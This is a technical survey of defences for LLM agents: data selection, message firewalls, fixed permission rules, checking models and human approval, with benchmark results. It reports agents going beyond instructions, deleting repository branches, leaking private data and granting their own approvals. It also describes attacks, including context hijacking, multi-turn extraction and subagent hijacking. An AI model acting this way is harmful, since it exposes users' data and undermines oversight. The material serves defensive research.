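Whether an agent should share a fact depends on the situation, since a clinic may need a list of medications that a restaurant doesn't. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity accordingly defines privacy as a flow of information that fits the norms of its setting. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi et al., 2024) describes an attack called context hijacking, in which an attacker exploits this dependence by inventing a different setting. In the paper's example, an agent booking a restaurant table receives a message saying that aliens will attack the Earth unless it reveals the user's age. The agent concludes that preventing the attack matters more than keeping the age private, and reveals it.

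AirGapAgent divides the work between two models:

1. The user states the task before the agent contacts anyone.
2. A selecting model reads the task and the user's records, and decides field by field what the task requires.
3. A second model receives only the selected fields and talks to the outsider. Nothing the outsider writes goes back to the selecting model.
4. If the outsider asks for a missing field, the agent can refer the request to the user, who may approve that field.

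Let U be the user's records, t the task and q the outsider's question. An ordinary agent answers with A(q, t, U). AirGapAgent answers with

A(q, t, M(t, U)),

where M is the selecting model. Since q isn't an input to M, an attacker who completely controls A can obtain only the fields in M(t, U). The outward-facing agent still reads untrusted content and communicates externally, which are two of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, but it has only a small part of the private data.

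### The 2024 experiment

Bagdasarian and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra to generate 20 user profiles, each with 26 fields such as name, medications and religion. They also used it to label which fields were appropriate to share in each of eight tasks. An outsider then asked for one field, either plainly or with a false justification that Gemini generated. The table covers the 20 fields and six tasks with the clearest labels. "Withheld" is the proportion of private fields the agent did not reveal, and "shared" is the proportion of appropriate fields it provided when asked plainly.

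| Model | Withheld under attack, one agent | Withheld under attack, AirGapAgent | Shared, one agent | Shared, AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

Without an attack, the single agents withheld 89 to 96% of the private fields, so the false justifications caused most of the leaks. Across all 26 fields and eight tasks, AirGapAgent with Gemini Ultra withheld 93.2% under attack in multiple-choice tests and 84.2% when it answered in its own words.

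These models are long obsolete. The argument that an attacker can't extract data the agent doesn't have applies to any model, but the quality of the selection depends on the model. With Gemini Ultra, the selecting model left out 90% of the private items on average, but it left out the user's age only half the time. Gemini Ultra also wrote the labels that the test used as correct answers, which may have inflated its results. Each conversation was a single question and answer, so the experiment didn't test persistent questioning.

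### Two firewalls around an assistant

AirGapAgent passes each field in full or not at all, and the outsider's messages still reach the second model as free text. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) addresses both limits with two filters for a user's assistant that negotiates with a company's agent over many messages. One filters incoming messages, and the other filters the user's data.

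The incoming filter uses a model to convert each message into fields from a fixed list, such as a price or a star rating. Ordinary software then deletes any field that isn't on the list or has an invalid value. No list could contain every hotel, so the software replaces each hotel's name with an opaque variable such as `hotel_1`.

Suppose a travel agent offers two hotels in Berlin, then asks for the user's budget and employer, mentioning corporate discounts. The converting model passes on the prices, the dates and the budget question, which becomes `budget_confirmation_needed: yes`. It drops the question about the employer because the list of valid fields has no field for it. Even if an injection takes over the converting model, that model can still pass on only valid fields.

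The outgoing filter sits between the assistant and the user's records. When the assistant looks something up, a model rewrites the result according to rules for that kind of task. A street address becomes "departing from Paris area", and a medical checkup on June 10 becomes "not available June 10". The rewriting model receives only the records and the rules, not the outsider's messages or the assistant's query, which an outsider may have influenced.

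Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the field lists and the rules from sample conversations. Abdelnabi and colleagues then tested the design on *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), a benchmark of 864 attacks in conversations about travel, property and insurance. Across the three domains with GPT-5, the attack success rate fell from 84.7% to 10.2% for attempts to extract private data, and from 60.4% to 3.4% for attempts to manipulate the assistant's actions. The travel tests show what each filter contributed:

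| Filters in use | Private data extracted | Assistant manipulated | Required parts of the trip planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Outgoing only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Incoming only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

The incoming filter protected private data at least as well as the outgoing filter, which was designed for that purpose, probably because the incoming filter removed most of the questions and the pressure to answer them. An assistant that shares private data without being asked still needs the outgoing filter.

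The remaining privacy failures mostly involved too much detail, such as naming "rock climbing and scuba diving" when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. None came from an outsider defeating the software check. About three quarters of the remaining manipulations were valid offers the user didn't need, such as insurance add-ons. A false price in a valid field also gets through, as with the typed channels described earlier. The incoming filter suits subjects with a predictable vocabulary, and Abdelnabi and colleagues expect it to work less well for open-ended tasks such as programming.

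Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested an adaptation of AirGapAgent on some of the travel attacks, again with GPT-5. Outsiders extracted private data in 67.3% of attempts, compared with 5.5% against the two firewalls. They attribute this to AirGapAgent passing on relevant data in full detail. That can't be the whole explanation, because 64.6% of the attacks on data unrelated to the trip also succeeded, and a good selection would have left that data out. The model that selected the data had a broad task description covering activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance, which may have made almost everything seem relevant. The firewalls' result also reflects the filtering of incoming messages, which AirGapAgent doesn't attempt. With only the outgoing filter, which does a job closer to AirGapAgent's, 29.3% of the full set of travel attacks succeeded.

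### Booking a doctor's appointment

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book an appointment at a particular clinic next week about a sore knee. A design that combines AirGapAgent's selection with the firewalls' rewriting might divide the user's records like this:

| In the user's records | What the outward-facing agent gets |
|---|---|
| Name, date of birth and phone number | All three in full |
| Calendar, including a job interview and a therapy session | "Free Monday morning and Thursday after 15:00" |
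| Request to see a doctor about a sore knee | "Knee pain" |
| Medications, mental health and family medical history | Nothing |
| Home address, Social Security number and religion | Nothing |

The wording of the task can greatly affect how much data the selecting model releases. In the AirGapAgent experiment, the task closest to booking an appointment was answering questions from a doctor's office before one. Bagdasarian and colleagues compared four models' labels for that task, and at least three of the four would have released 17 of the 26 fields, including medications, family medical history and pet ownership. All four would have withheld the Social Security number, driver's license and religion. A selecting model that interprets "book an appointment" as "deal with the clinic" could therefore release most of a medical record.

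Now suppose the clinic unexpectedly asks which medications the user takes:

1. The incoming filter converts the question to `medications_needed: yes` and drops any explanation the clinic gave.
2. The outward-facing agent doesn't have the list, so it tells the clinic that it has to check.
3. The controller shows the user which field the clinic wants and which task the request concerns.
4. If the user agrees, the controller releases the medication list for this task only. Otherwise the agent offers to have the user discuss medications at the visit.

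Sending the clinic's question back to the selecting model would be simpler but would undo the separation, because a claim that new regulations require a full medical history would then reach the model that can see that history. Reducing each request to one of 26 field names would block that claim, but a dishonest clinic could still ask for all 26 fields one at a time, so someone other than the clinic has to decide which requests are reasonable.

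AirGapAgent leaves that decision to the user, and even allows the outsider to ask the user directly. A dishonest clinic could then try to deceive the user with the same story that failed on the agent. Asking can also be disruptive. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that make bookings and purchases for a simulated user with 12 private details. An agent could succeed at every task by asking before each step, but it would interrupt the user several times per task.

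The outward-facing agent may also look for the missing field elsewhere. *GapLeak* (2026) tested web agents in three frameworks with six models and found that missing information led agents to search sources they weren't authorized to use. Manipulated instructions on a website then got them to disclose what they had found. Telling agents to use only what they needed partly reduced the leaks but also lowered task success. In the clinic example, an agent that can open the user's mailbox might find the medications in an email from a pharmacy. Selecting which data to pass on protects only what the outward-facing agent can't reach another way, so the designer also has to remove the agent's access to the mailbox.

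### Deciding what is necessary

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists a problem that is still unsolved, which is how to work out what data an ordinary-language request requires. The four models that labelled the AirGapAgent data split two against two on 19 of 208 combinations of field and task, including whether a social worker who asks about a patient's depression needs the patient's name. When asked plain questions, AirGapAgent withheld 96.8% of private fields, but this fell to 68.6% when the task description gave only a general area such as "healthcare".

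Newer models differ widely in how well they judge what is appropriate to share. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 models on 117 everyday requests with no attacker involved, such as sending a colleague the office-supply entries from a mixed shopping list. Twelve models shared something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14.0% of the tasks it attempted and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although Gemini included the required information more often. The researchers had searched for scenarios that made other models leak, so ordinary use would probably produce lower rates.

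Goel and Gurevych also tried a separate filter model that removed private details from finished messages without knowing the task. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but utility fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the filter also removed details the recipient needed. Instructing the agent to name the recipient and consider what that person should see worked better, cutting leaks in attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2% and raising utility to 86.3%.

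An instruction to consider the recipient is unlikely to be enough against an attacker. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) found that even carefully written privacy prompts remained vulnerable to new attacks, because the model still had to recognize that a situation was sensitive. The paper's defence enforces the limits in code, based on where each record came from. The instruction would probably do more good in the selecting model, which outsiders can't influence.

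A selecting model can also share some of an item's detail instead of all or none of it. *Minim* (2026) describes a filter on the user's side that scores each item on a screen for necessity and sensitivity, then keeps it, makes it less specific or removes it. In 662 tests, the filter reduced the exposure of irrelevant information by 89.9% compared with showing the agent everything.

### Data that reveals other data

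A field that looks harmless can reveal another that the selecting model withheld. For example, an email address often contains a person's name, from which an outsider may guess their gender. In the AirGapAgent experiment, the selecting model left gender out in 73% of the cases where it was private, but the outward-facing agent refused to state it in only 39% of them. Some of the answers it did give may have been wrong guesses.

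*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) describes an agent that mentioned a patient's prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly inferred from this that the patient had depression. In the clinic example, approving the medication list could therefore also reveal what is in the mental health field, so the user needs to see the actual list before approving it.

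Vague facts can identify someone when combined. Suppose a city has one million people, of whom 1 in 100 uses a wheelchair, 1 in 50 has a certain allergy and 1 in 20 has the same family structure as the user. If these traits are independent, about 1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 10 people have all three. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their outgoing filter rewrites each field separately and doesn't calculate what the fields reveal together. They also found private data inside permitted fields. One rule allowed "recent claim history" for an insurance quote, but the stored text listed specific equipment and amounts.

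### Leaks over many turns

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, notes that older data protection methods were designed for stored data and single releases. A conversation gives an outsider many chances to ask. Das and colleagues built an agent that answered an insurer's questions on a hospital's behalf. The agent had the patient's full record, with each item labeled as shareable or not. An attacking model that adapted its questions over up to 100 turns extracted the family medical history for 75% of the 20 patients. Repeating the AirGapAgent researchers' single-question attack up to 100 times worked for 15%.

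Honest conversations in these tests usually finished in two to five turns, while most of the successful attacks took ten to twenty. A limit on the number of turns would therefore stop many attacks and rarely cut off honest conversations, though some attacks succeed early. *Loose Lips* (2026) found that the rate of leaks between agents peaked in the first one or two turns, but six-turn conversations revealed up to three times as much distinct private information as a single turn.

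Das and colleagues didn't test an agent with preselected data. For such an agent, if Lᵢ is the set of fields revealed in turn i, and E is the set of fields the user approves along the way, then

L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ ⊆ M(t, U) ∪ E

for any number of turns n. An instruction to keep secrets offers no such limit. The limit doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the revealed fields, and it applies to only one task. A clinic that learns a patient's free times every week can gradually work out their routine.

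The selection also doesn't control where the data goes next. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) tested 485 scenarios in which cooperating agents passed information along during normal work. Even without an attack, private data reached agents that had no permission to see it in up to 52.2% of cases, depending on how the agents were connected. The paper's filter checks who will receive each message before removing anything. It preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5% for a filter that removed all sensitive data. However, it still let through 29.3% of unauthorized disclosures, and in 95.5% of those it had failed to recognize the private data in the text. FIDES labels avoid that failure because the controller doesn't have to recognize a secret after an agent has reworded it.

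## Separating the agent that proposes an action from the check that allows it

The designs so far control what an agent reads and what data it holds. A designer can also control who authorises its actions. Under separation of duties, no single party may both propose a sensitive action and approve it. For example, the clerk who prepares a payment doesn't also sign it. The rule comes from accounting and finance and is centuries older than computing (Jing, 2026, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*).

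A split between reading and acting determines which agent untrusted text can reach. Separation of duties allows one agent to read everything and propose anything, as long as something else decides whether the action runs. In the earlier notation, with trusted material T, untrusted material U and history I, the agent proposes an action

a = π(T, U, I),

and the controller runs it only if C(T, a) = allow, where C is the check. An injection in U can change a, but it can influence C only through a.

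This arrangement can also prevent harm that involves no attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a remote repository. A check on the deletion could have prevented this, while keeping untrusted text away from the agent would not have.

The rule fails if the proposer can obtain its own approval. According to an industry analysis that Jing cites, agents can do this by routing requests through each other.

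### What each kind of check can see

| Check | What it usually sees | What it can judge | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in code | The tool's name and inputs | Whether the call matches a rule | The rules allow a harmful call or block a necessary one |
| A second model | The proposed action, the user's request and sometimes untrusted content | Whether the action seems to serve the request | An attacker misleads it, or it misjudges what the user wanted |
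| A person | Whatever the product displays | Whether they want the action | They approve without reading |

CaMeL's policies on capability tags and COBRA's limits on each branch are fixed rules. Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, prefer this kind of check in their security guidance. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they insist that "the model is never the control". They recommend blocking every tool call that no rule permits, and sending high-impact actions to a person regardless of the software's confidence level.

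### Progent's rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place fixed rules between an ordinary agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and the inputs it may receive, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to do what a certain email says:

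1. The initial rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the account and posting to Slack. These rules allow new calls, so they need approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The model limits posting to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically.
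4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call and gives the agent the reason. The agent then posts the summary.

A solver, software that settles logical questions exactly, decides which changes need approval. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, Progent automatically accepts new rules P′ only if

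A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Even if an injection manipulates the model that writes the rules, the model can't add a permission without approval. This limits how much the rules allow, but doesn't ensure that they allow the right things. For instance, after step 2, the agent is allowed to post to anyone on Slack. An injection could then make the model narrow the rule to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept the change.

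With GPT-4o, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the approver accept every new permission. The solver therefore blocked nothing in these tests, and the low rates show how well the model wrote the rules and resisted the injections. Rules written from the request alone and never changed allowed 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks.

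The rate fell to 0% when a person reviewed the initial rules and every new permission. But this result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never approve a malicious address. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so the reviewer would have few to read.

Most of the remaining ASB attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that steers the agent towards a particular hotel. Shi and colleagues left two such attack goals out of their AgentDojo tests. Progent doesn't cover agents that click on screens.

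Zheng and colleagues' source-tracking checker also lets a model propose permissions but not grant them. In the earlier example of the PDFs and the issue report, the model has to point to the words in the user's request that name the repository, and ordinary code verifies the reference. If the name came from a PDF, the code finds no such words in the request and rejects the proposed permission. The checker accepted no unsafe action in 3,746 replayed events, but the researchers haven't yet tested it against attacks designed for it.

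### Why a second model can make the same mistake

Some decisions depend on meaning. A rule can allow email to a colleague, but it can't easily determine whether the user would want to send a particular message. A second model can try to judge this, but if it reads the same web page as the agent, the page can mislead both. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes cascading attacks, in which injected text compromises the defending model along with the agent. The paper's system instead applies fixed rules to labelled agents and tools.

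The benefit of a second model depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the agent:

P(both fail) = P(agent fails) × P(check fails, given that the agent has failed).

Suppose an injection fools the agent and the checking model 10% of the time each. If the failures are independent, an attack gets past both 1% of the time. If the check fails whenever the agent does, the rate stays at 10%, and the second model adds cost but no protection. Using a different model for the check may reduce the overlap, but both models would still read text the attacker wrote.

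The remedy is to give the checking model only the user's request and the proposed action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool results, because injections arrive there, and the agent's own messages, because they might persuade the checking model to allow a bad action. Suppose a file tells the agent to upload the user's passwords to a website for "validation". The checking model receives the upload command without the file's text, alongside user messages that never requested an upload.

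A checking model that doesn't see the tool results can't determine where a value came from. If the user asks the agent to cancel a computing job and the agent proposes cancelling job abc123, the checking model can't tell whether a search returned that name or the agent invented it.

In Anthropic's tests, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. A version given only the tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

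A blocked agent can also try again. Claude Code stops after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If each of three attempts independently had a 5.7% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.943³, or about 16%. The real figure should be lower because similar attempts probably tend to be blocked together, but the single-attempt rate still understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

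### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google Chrome applies the same idea to an agent that uses websites. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the planning model reads web pages to choose its next action, so an injection can mislead it. A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each proposed action against the user's goal without reading the untrusted content. Google drew partly on the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL, but here the planner itself reads that content.

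1. The planner proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to the cart.
2. The critic receives metadata about the action, but no unfiltered web content.
3. If the action serves the user's goal, the browser carries it out.
4. Otherwise the critic vetoes it and sends feedback, and the planner tries another approach. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner, but says it also has a simpler job. Suppose the user asks for the best-reviewed blue T-shirt under $30. The critic can reject a bank transfer because it's unrelated to the request. But adding the wrong shirt to the cart looks much the same to the critic as adding the right one. It can't read the reviews, so it can't tell whether the planner relied on fake ones, and it has no independent evidence of the real price if the page shows a false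 one.

Parker doesn't specify what the metadata contains. If it includes the text that the planner wants to type into a form, an attacker may have influenced that text and could try to manipulate the critic through it. Parker claims that web content can't poison the critic directly, which leaves this indirect route open. If the metadata leaves the text out, the critic can't check that text for private data.

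Chrome has other safeguards for some of these cases. A gating function, also isolated from web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. The design lets the agent read some sites and both read and act on others, though Google first released a simpler version that tracked only the second group. Fixed code requires the user's confirmation before the agent opens any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. The agent is also supposed to pause before making a purchase or sending a message, but that depends partly on models recognising the action as sensitive.

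The critic was still in use in August 2026. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described it as part of Chrome's auto browse feature and said it analysed only an action's metadata. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how many attacks the critic stops or how many legitimate actions it vetoes. Auto browse was first available only to paying subscribers in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*, and Google has since extended it to subscribers in India. Google tests the feature on thousands of simulated websites, according to its *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, and the tests include injections hidden in text, images and accessibility labels.

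Google gives the equivalent check in its Gemini agent more context. *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes an Action Safety Agent that compares the exact proposed action with the user's request and the steps taken so far, and asks the user to confirm high-impact actions. The earlier steps could help it detect a harmful sequence of harmless-looking actions, but they could also expose it to attacker-written text unless the software removes that text first.

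### Jing's test of separated roles

Jing studied what happens after an agent proposes an action. In the system, a planner drafts actions, and a gate with 17 fixed rules allows each one, denies it or asks a person. An executor runs approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The 313 test cases include normal work, openly dangerous operations, attempts to disguise a forbidden operation, changes made after approval, and broken components.

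These are the results for normal work and for the 117 disguised operations that could actually have run:

| Version | Disguised operations permitted | Normal tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 98.3% | 0% |
| Fixed rules on the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, an operating-system limit on which files the agent can change, accounts for the last large drop in attacks and for the entire loss of utility. The gate blocked none of the 54 normal tasks, but the sandbox stopped six because it allowed changes in fewer places than the gate did. Matching the two sets of limits could recover some of those tasks.

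The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks for real, five of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly a coincidence, since the simulation had predicted a different set of five. The full system also did worse on openly dangerous operations, wrongly permitting 23.0% of them.

An early version of the gate approved only a description of an action, so an agent could get approval and then change the file that would run. Jing then tied each approval to the file's exact contents, which raised the share of such changes the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another flaw let an agent reuse an approval. Tests that ran the actions exposed both problems, which design reviews had missed.

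Jing also tested three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) without this machinery, giving them only a system prompt that told them to get explicit approval before any dangerous action. They judged 150 cases, five times each. They "permitted" the operation in 349 (78.1%) of the 447 readable decisions on openly dangerous operations.

The 78.1% figure includes requests for approval, which Jing counted as permission on the assumption that the agent would grant its own requests. It therefore doesn't measure how often the models chose to go ahead, and it doesn't describe the four-role system. GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous operation by this measure, although it asked for approval in 32.7% of all its decisions. The figure would be lower if a careful person answered the requests. The experiment does show that a prompt telling an agent to ask first offers little protection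 if nobody else has to answer.

The models were also inconsistent. Jing set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but the models made the same decision all five times in only 48.7 to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A check could therefore work once and fail on the same action the next time. The fixed gate always returns the same decision for the same action and rules.

All these tests ran on one Windows computer and began with a proposed action rather than an injection. They measure how well the gate contains an agent that is already misbehaving, but not how often an attacker could make one misbehave.

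### The habit of clicking "OK"

All of these systems pass some decisions to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also ran a controlled study, in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

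Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The model that checks actions in Claude Code blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most human approvals with its own product. The testers also weren't working on code they cared about, and developers who care about their code might do better. But the gap is large, and the decline within sessions is consistent with repetition reducing attention.

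In this study, requiring a person's approval for every request as well as the automatic check's would have helped very little. The testers rejected only six commands that the model allowed, so together they would have blocked 943 of 1,053 commands, or 89.6%.

Evidence from real use also favors the automatic check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and users may choose manual approval for riskier work.

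Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A product that asks for permission too often can therefore end up with no human check.

Asking users to approve larger decisions may work better than asking about each action. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about how to do the work rather than whether it was safe, but they suggest that people were reading the plans. Each step still needs checking, because an injection may change what the agent does after the user approves the plan.

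## Separation in products and deployed systems

Claude Code's action check and Chrome's critic are in everyday use, but the acting agent in both products can still read untrusted content. Products that keep such content away from the acting agent are rarer. An August 2026 SC Media article by an employee of the security company Sophos reported that no mainstream agent software had adopted the Dual LLM pattern or CaMeL. It named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI.

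In early December 2026, as in October 2025, a separate model read most web pages for Claude Code's main agent. Its answer went back as ordinary text to the main agent, which holds the tools. Willison's pattern forbids passing the answer back this way. OpenClaw recommends a similar arrangement and leaves users to set it up.

### How Claude Code reads a web page

*Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) describes how the earlier version worked:

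1. Claude supplies a web address and a question about the page.
2. The software checks the site against a list of blocked domains and downloads the page.
3. It converts the page to simply formatted text and trims it if it is long.
4. Haiku, a small and fast model, reads the text and answers the question.
5. Claude receives the answer and a few details about the download.

The newer version gives this job to a subagent, an agent that the main agent starts for a single task. According to Anthropic, users who sign in with a claude.ai account have a built-in subagent called web-fetch. The main agent sends it the page's address and the question, and the subagent fetches the page, reads it and replies. In this setup, the main agent has no web-fetching tool of its own. The subagent also runs on Haiku by default.

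Anthropic lists the separate context among Claude Code's protections against prompt injection. It makes an attack harder because an injection has to be passed on as part of an answer to a particular question. But the answer is free text, so a page can still contain instructions for what it should say, as bug reports did in the case of Twin Agent's reading agent.

Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the web-fetch subagent has a tool. If Claude's question to the subagent quotes a confidential error message, a malicious page could try to make the subagent request a second address with that message written into it. The user's rules about permitted sites also apply to the subagent's requests, and in the default mode a checking model reviews fetches and can block them. These checks make a leak less likely, but they would be unnecessary if the subagent couldn't make requests.

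The split also covers only some of the untrusted content that Claude Code handles. Web searches return page titles and addresses to the agent that ran the search. The main agent reads project files and command output directly, and it can download a page with a shell command unless a rule or sandbox blocks it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes a malware check and then loads a poisoned introductory file directly into the model's context.

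Developers who build agents on Anthropic's models don't get the split automatically. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a version that returns the full text of a page to the same model that requested it. For developers worried about data theft, Anthropic suggests allowing only certain sites, limiting the number of fetches or turning the tool off.

### What subagents share with the main agent

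Claude Code's users can define subagents for other jobs. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends them mainly for side tasks whose long output would fill up the main conversation, though it also mentions restricting tools. A fork is a special subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation. OpenClaw has subagents too, which OpenClaw's *Session Tools* describes. These are the default arrangements:

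| Subagent | What the main agent passes to it | Tools it can use | Form of its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, web-fetch | A web address and a question | Web fetching | Free-text answer |
| Claude Code, user-defined | A description of the task | Most of the main agent's | Free-text report |
| Claude Code, fork | The whole conversation | All of the main agent's | Free-text report |
| OpenClaw | A description of the task | All except those that manage sessions | Free-text message in the chat |

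A user-defined subagent in Anthropic's Claude Code doesn't see the earlier conversation, but it loads the project's standing instructions and inherits the main agent's permission rules. Even when it works in the background, it can run shell commands, edit files, fetch pages and use every external service connected through MCP.

The subagent doesn't need its own credentials for any of this. It can use the main agent's existing connections to those services, and it starts in the same folder on the same computer. An attacker who takes over such a subagent through an injection therefore gains most of what they would have gained from the main agent. Chen and colleagues call this "replicating authority", which describes the default settings well.

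A developer can limit a Claude Code subagent to a short list of tools. But if the developer turns on persistent memory, Claude Code also gives the subagent tools to read, write and edit files, even if they aren't on the list. Memory creates another risk, because Claude Code puts the first part of the memory file into the subagent's prompt each time it starts. An injection that reached the file in one session could affect the next.

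Claude Code scans a subagent's report before the main agent reads it. If the report contains text that imitates the product's own messages, the software inserts a backslash so that the text no longer looks genuine. It also adds a warning line if the report mentions a setting that turns off permission checks. The scan removes nothing and doesn't check whether the content is malicious, so a sentence such as "the tests will pass once you upload the configuration file to this address" would probably reach the main agent unmarked. Anthropic says that the scan does not replace limiting what a subagent can reach.

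Under another of Claude Code's rules, no message from an agent can count as the user's approval of a pending request or change a subagent's permissions. This rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack. A hijacked subagent can still persuade the main agent to propose a harmful action, but it can't approve that action on the user's behalf.

### OpenClaw's reader agent

OpenClaw can start a session automatically when an email arrives in Gmail. Each email gets its own session, so one email can't influence the conversation about another. But OpenClaw's security documentation warns that the agent in that session keeps its usual tools and file access.

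OpenClaw advises users to send untrusted mail to a "reader agent" that is read-only or has no tools. The reader writes a summary, which the user's setup passes to the main agent. OpenClaw presents this as a way to reduce the damage from an attack, which is fair because a reader without tools can't send mail or run a command, whatever instructions an email contains.

The main agent has less protection. Cheng and Tsao's encouraging results for this kind of split came from attacks written for a single agent. An attacker who knows about the reader can target both agents, for example by asking for a summary that says the user wants a certain file forwarded. The main agent then has to recognise the trick from the summary, which contains less evidence than the original email.

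Describing the summary as the work of the user's own agent could increase the risk of injection. Anthropic notes that subagents can isolate untrusted content by returning structured facts, but warns that they create a new route for injection if the main agent trusts their output more than raw tool results. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this boundary laundering with CaMeL agents.

Of the two versions of the reader that OpenClaw recommends, the one with no tools is safer because it can reveal only the email. A read-only reader may still be able to open private files, and an injection could make it quote them in the summary. If it can also fetch web pages, it has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, even though it can't change any files.

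Several of OpenClaw's defaults also weaken the separation. Agents can message each other unless the user turns this off, and an empty list of permitted pairs allows every pair. A compromised reader that kept the messaging tool could therefore contact an agent with far more power than the one meant to receive its summary. Sandboxing is optional, and without it commands run directly on the machine that hosts OpenClaw. The user also has to remove the main agent's web tools, or that agent will read untrusted pages directly.

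OpenClaw marks outside text as untrusted before a model reads it. It also removes character sequences that some self-hosted models would interpret as the start of a new speaker's turn. This blocks one way of forging a message from the user or operator, but it leaves plainly worded instructions in the text.

A stricter setup would use the narrower channels described earlier, such as fixed categories for sorting mail or a summary that only the user sees. The free-text version is easier to set up and handles requests that nobody anticipated, which is probably why OpenClaw recommends it.

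### Two studies of local agents

A limit on an agent's tools works only if the software around the model enforces it correctly. Two studies from June 2026 examined that software in agents that run on the user's own computer, often called "Claw-like" agents after OpenClaw.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied flaws in OpenClaw's source code and traced how the software turns a request into an action. One component builds the prompt, another interprets the model's reply, and others load add-on skills, save memories, check permissions and run tools. Every component has the agent's full privileges on the computer, so nothing inside the program keeps a fault in one component from affecting the rest.

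This is a description of the architecture, which the study didn't test with attacks. What Zhang and colleagues measured was how well automated code checkers could find known flaws. They collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, wrote search rules based on 229 of them, and tested the rules on 217 later ones:

| Code checker | Later flaws found with existing rules | Later flaws found with the new rules |
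|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

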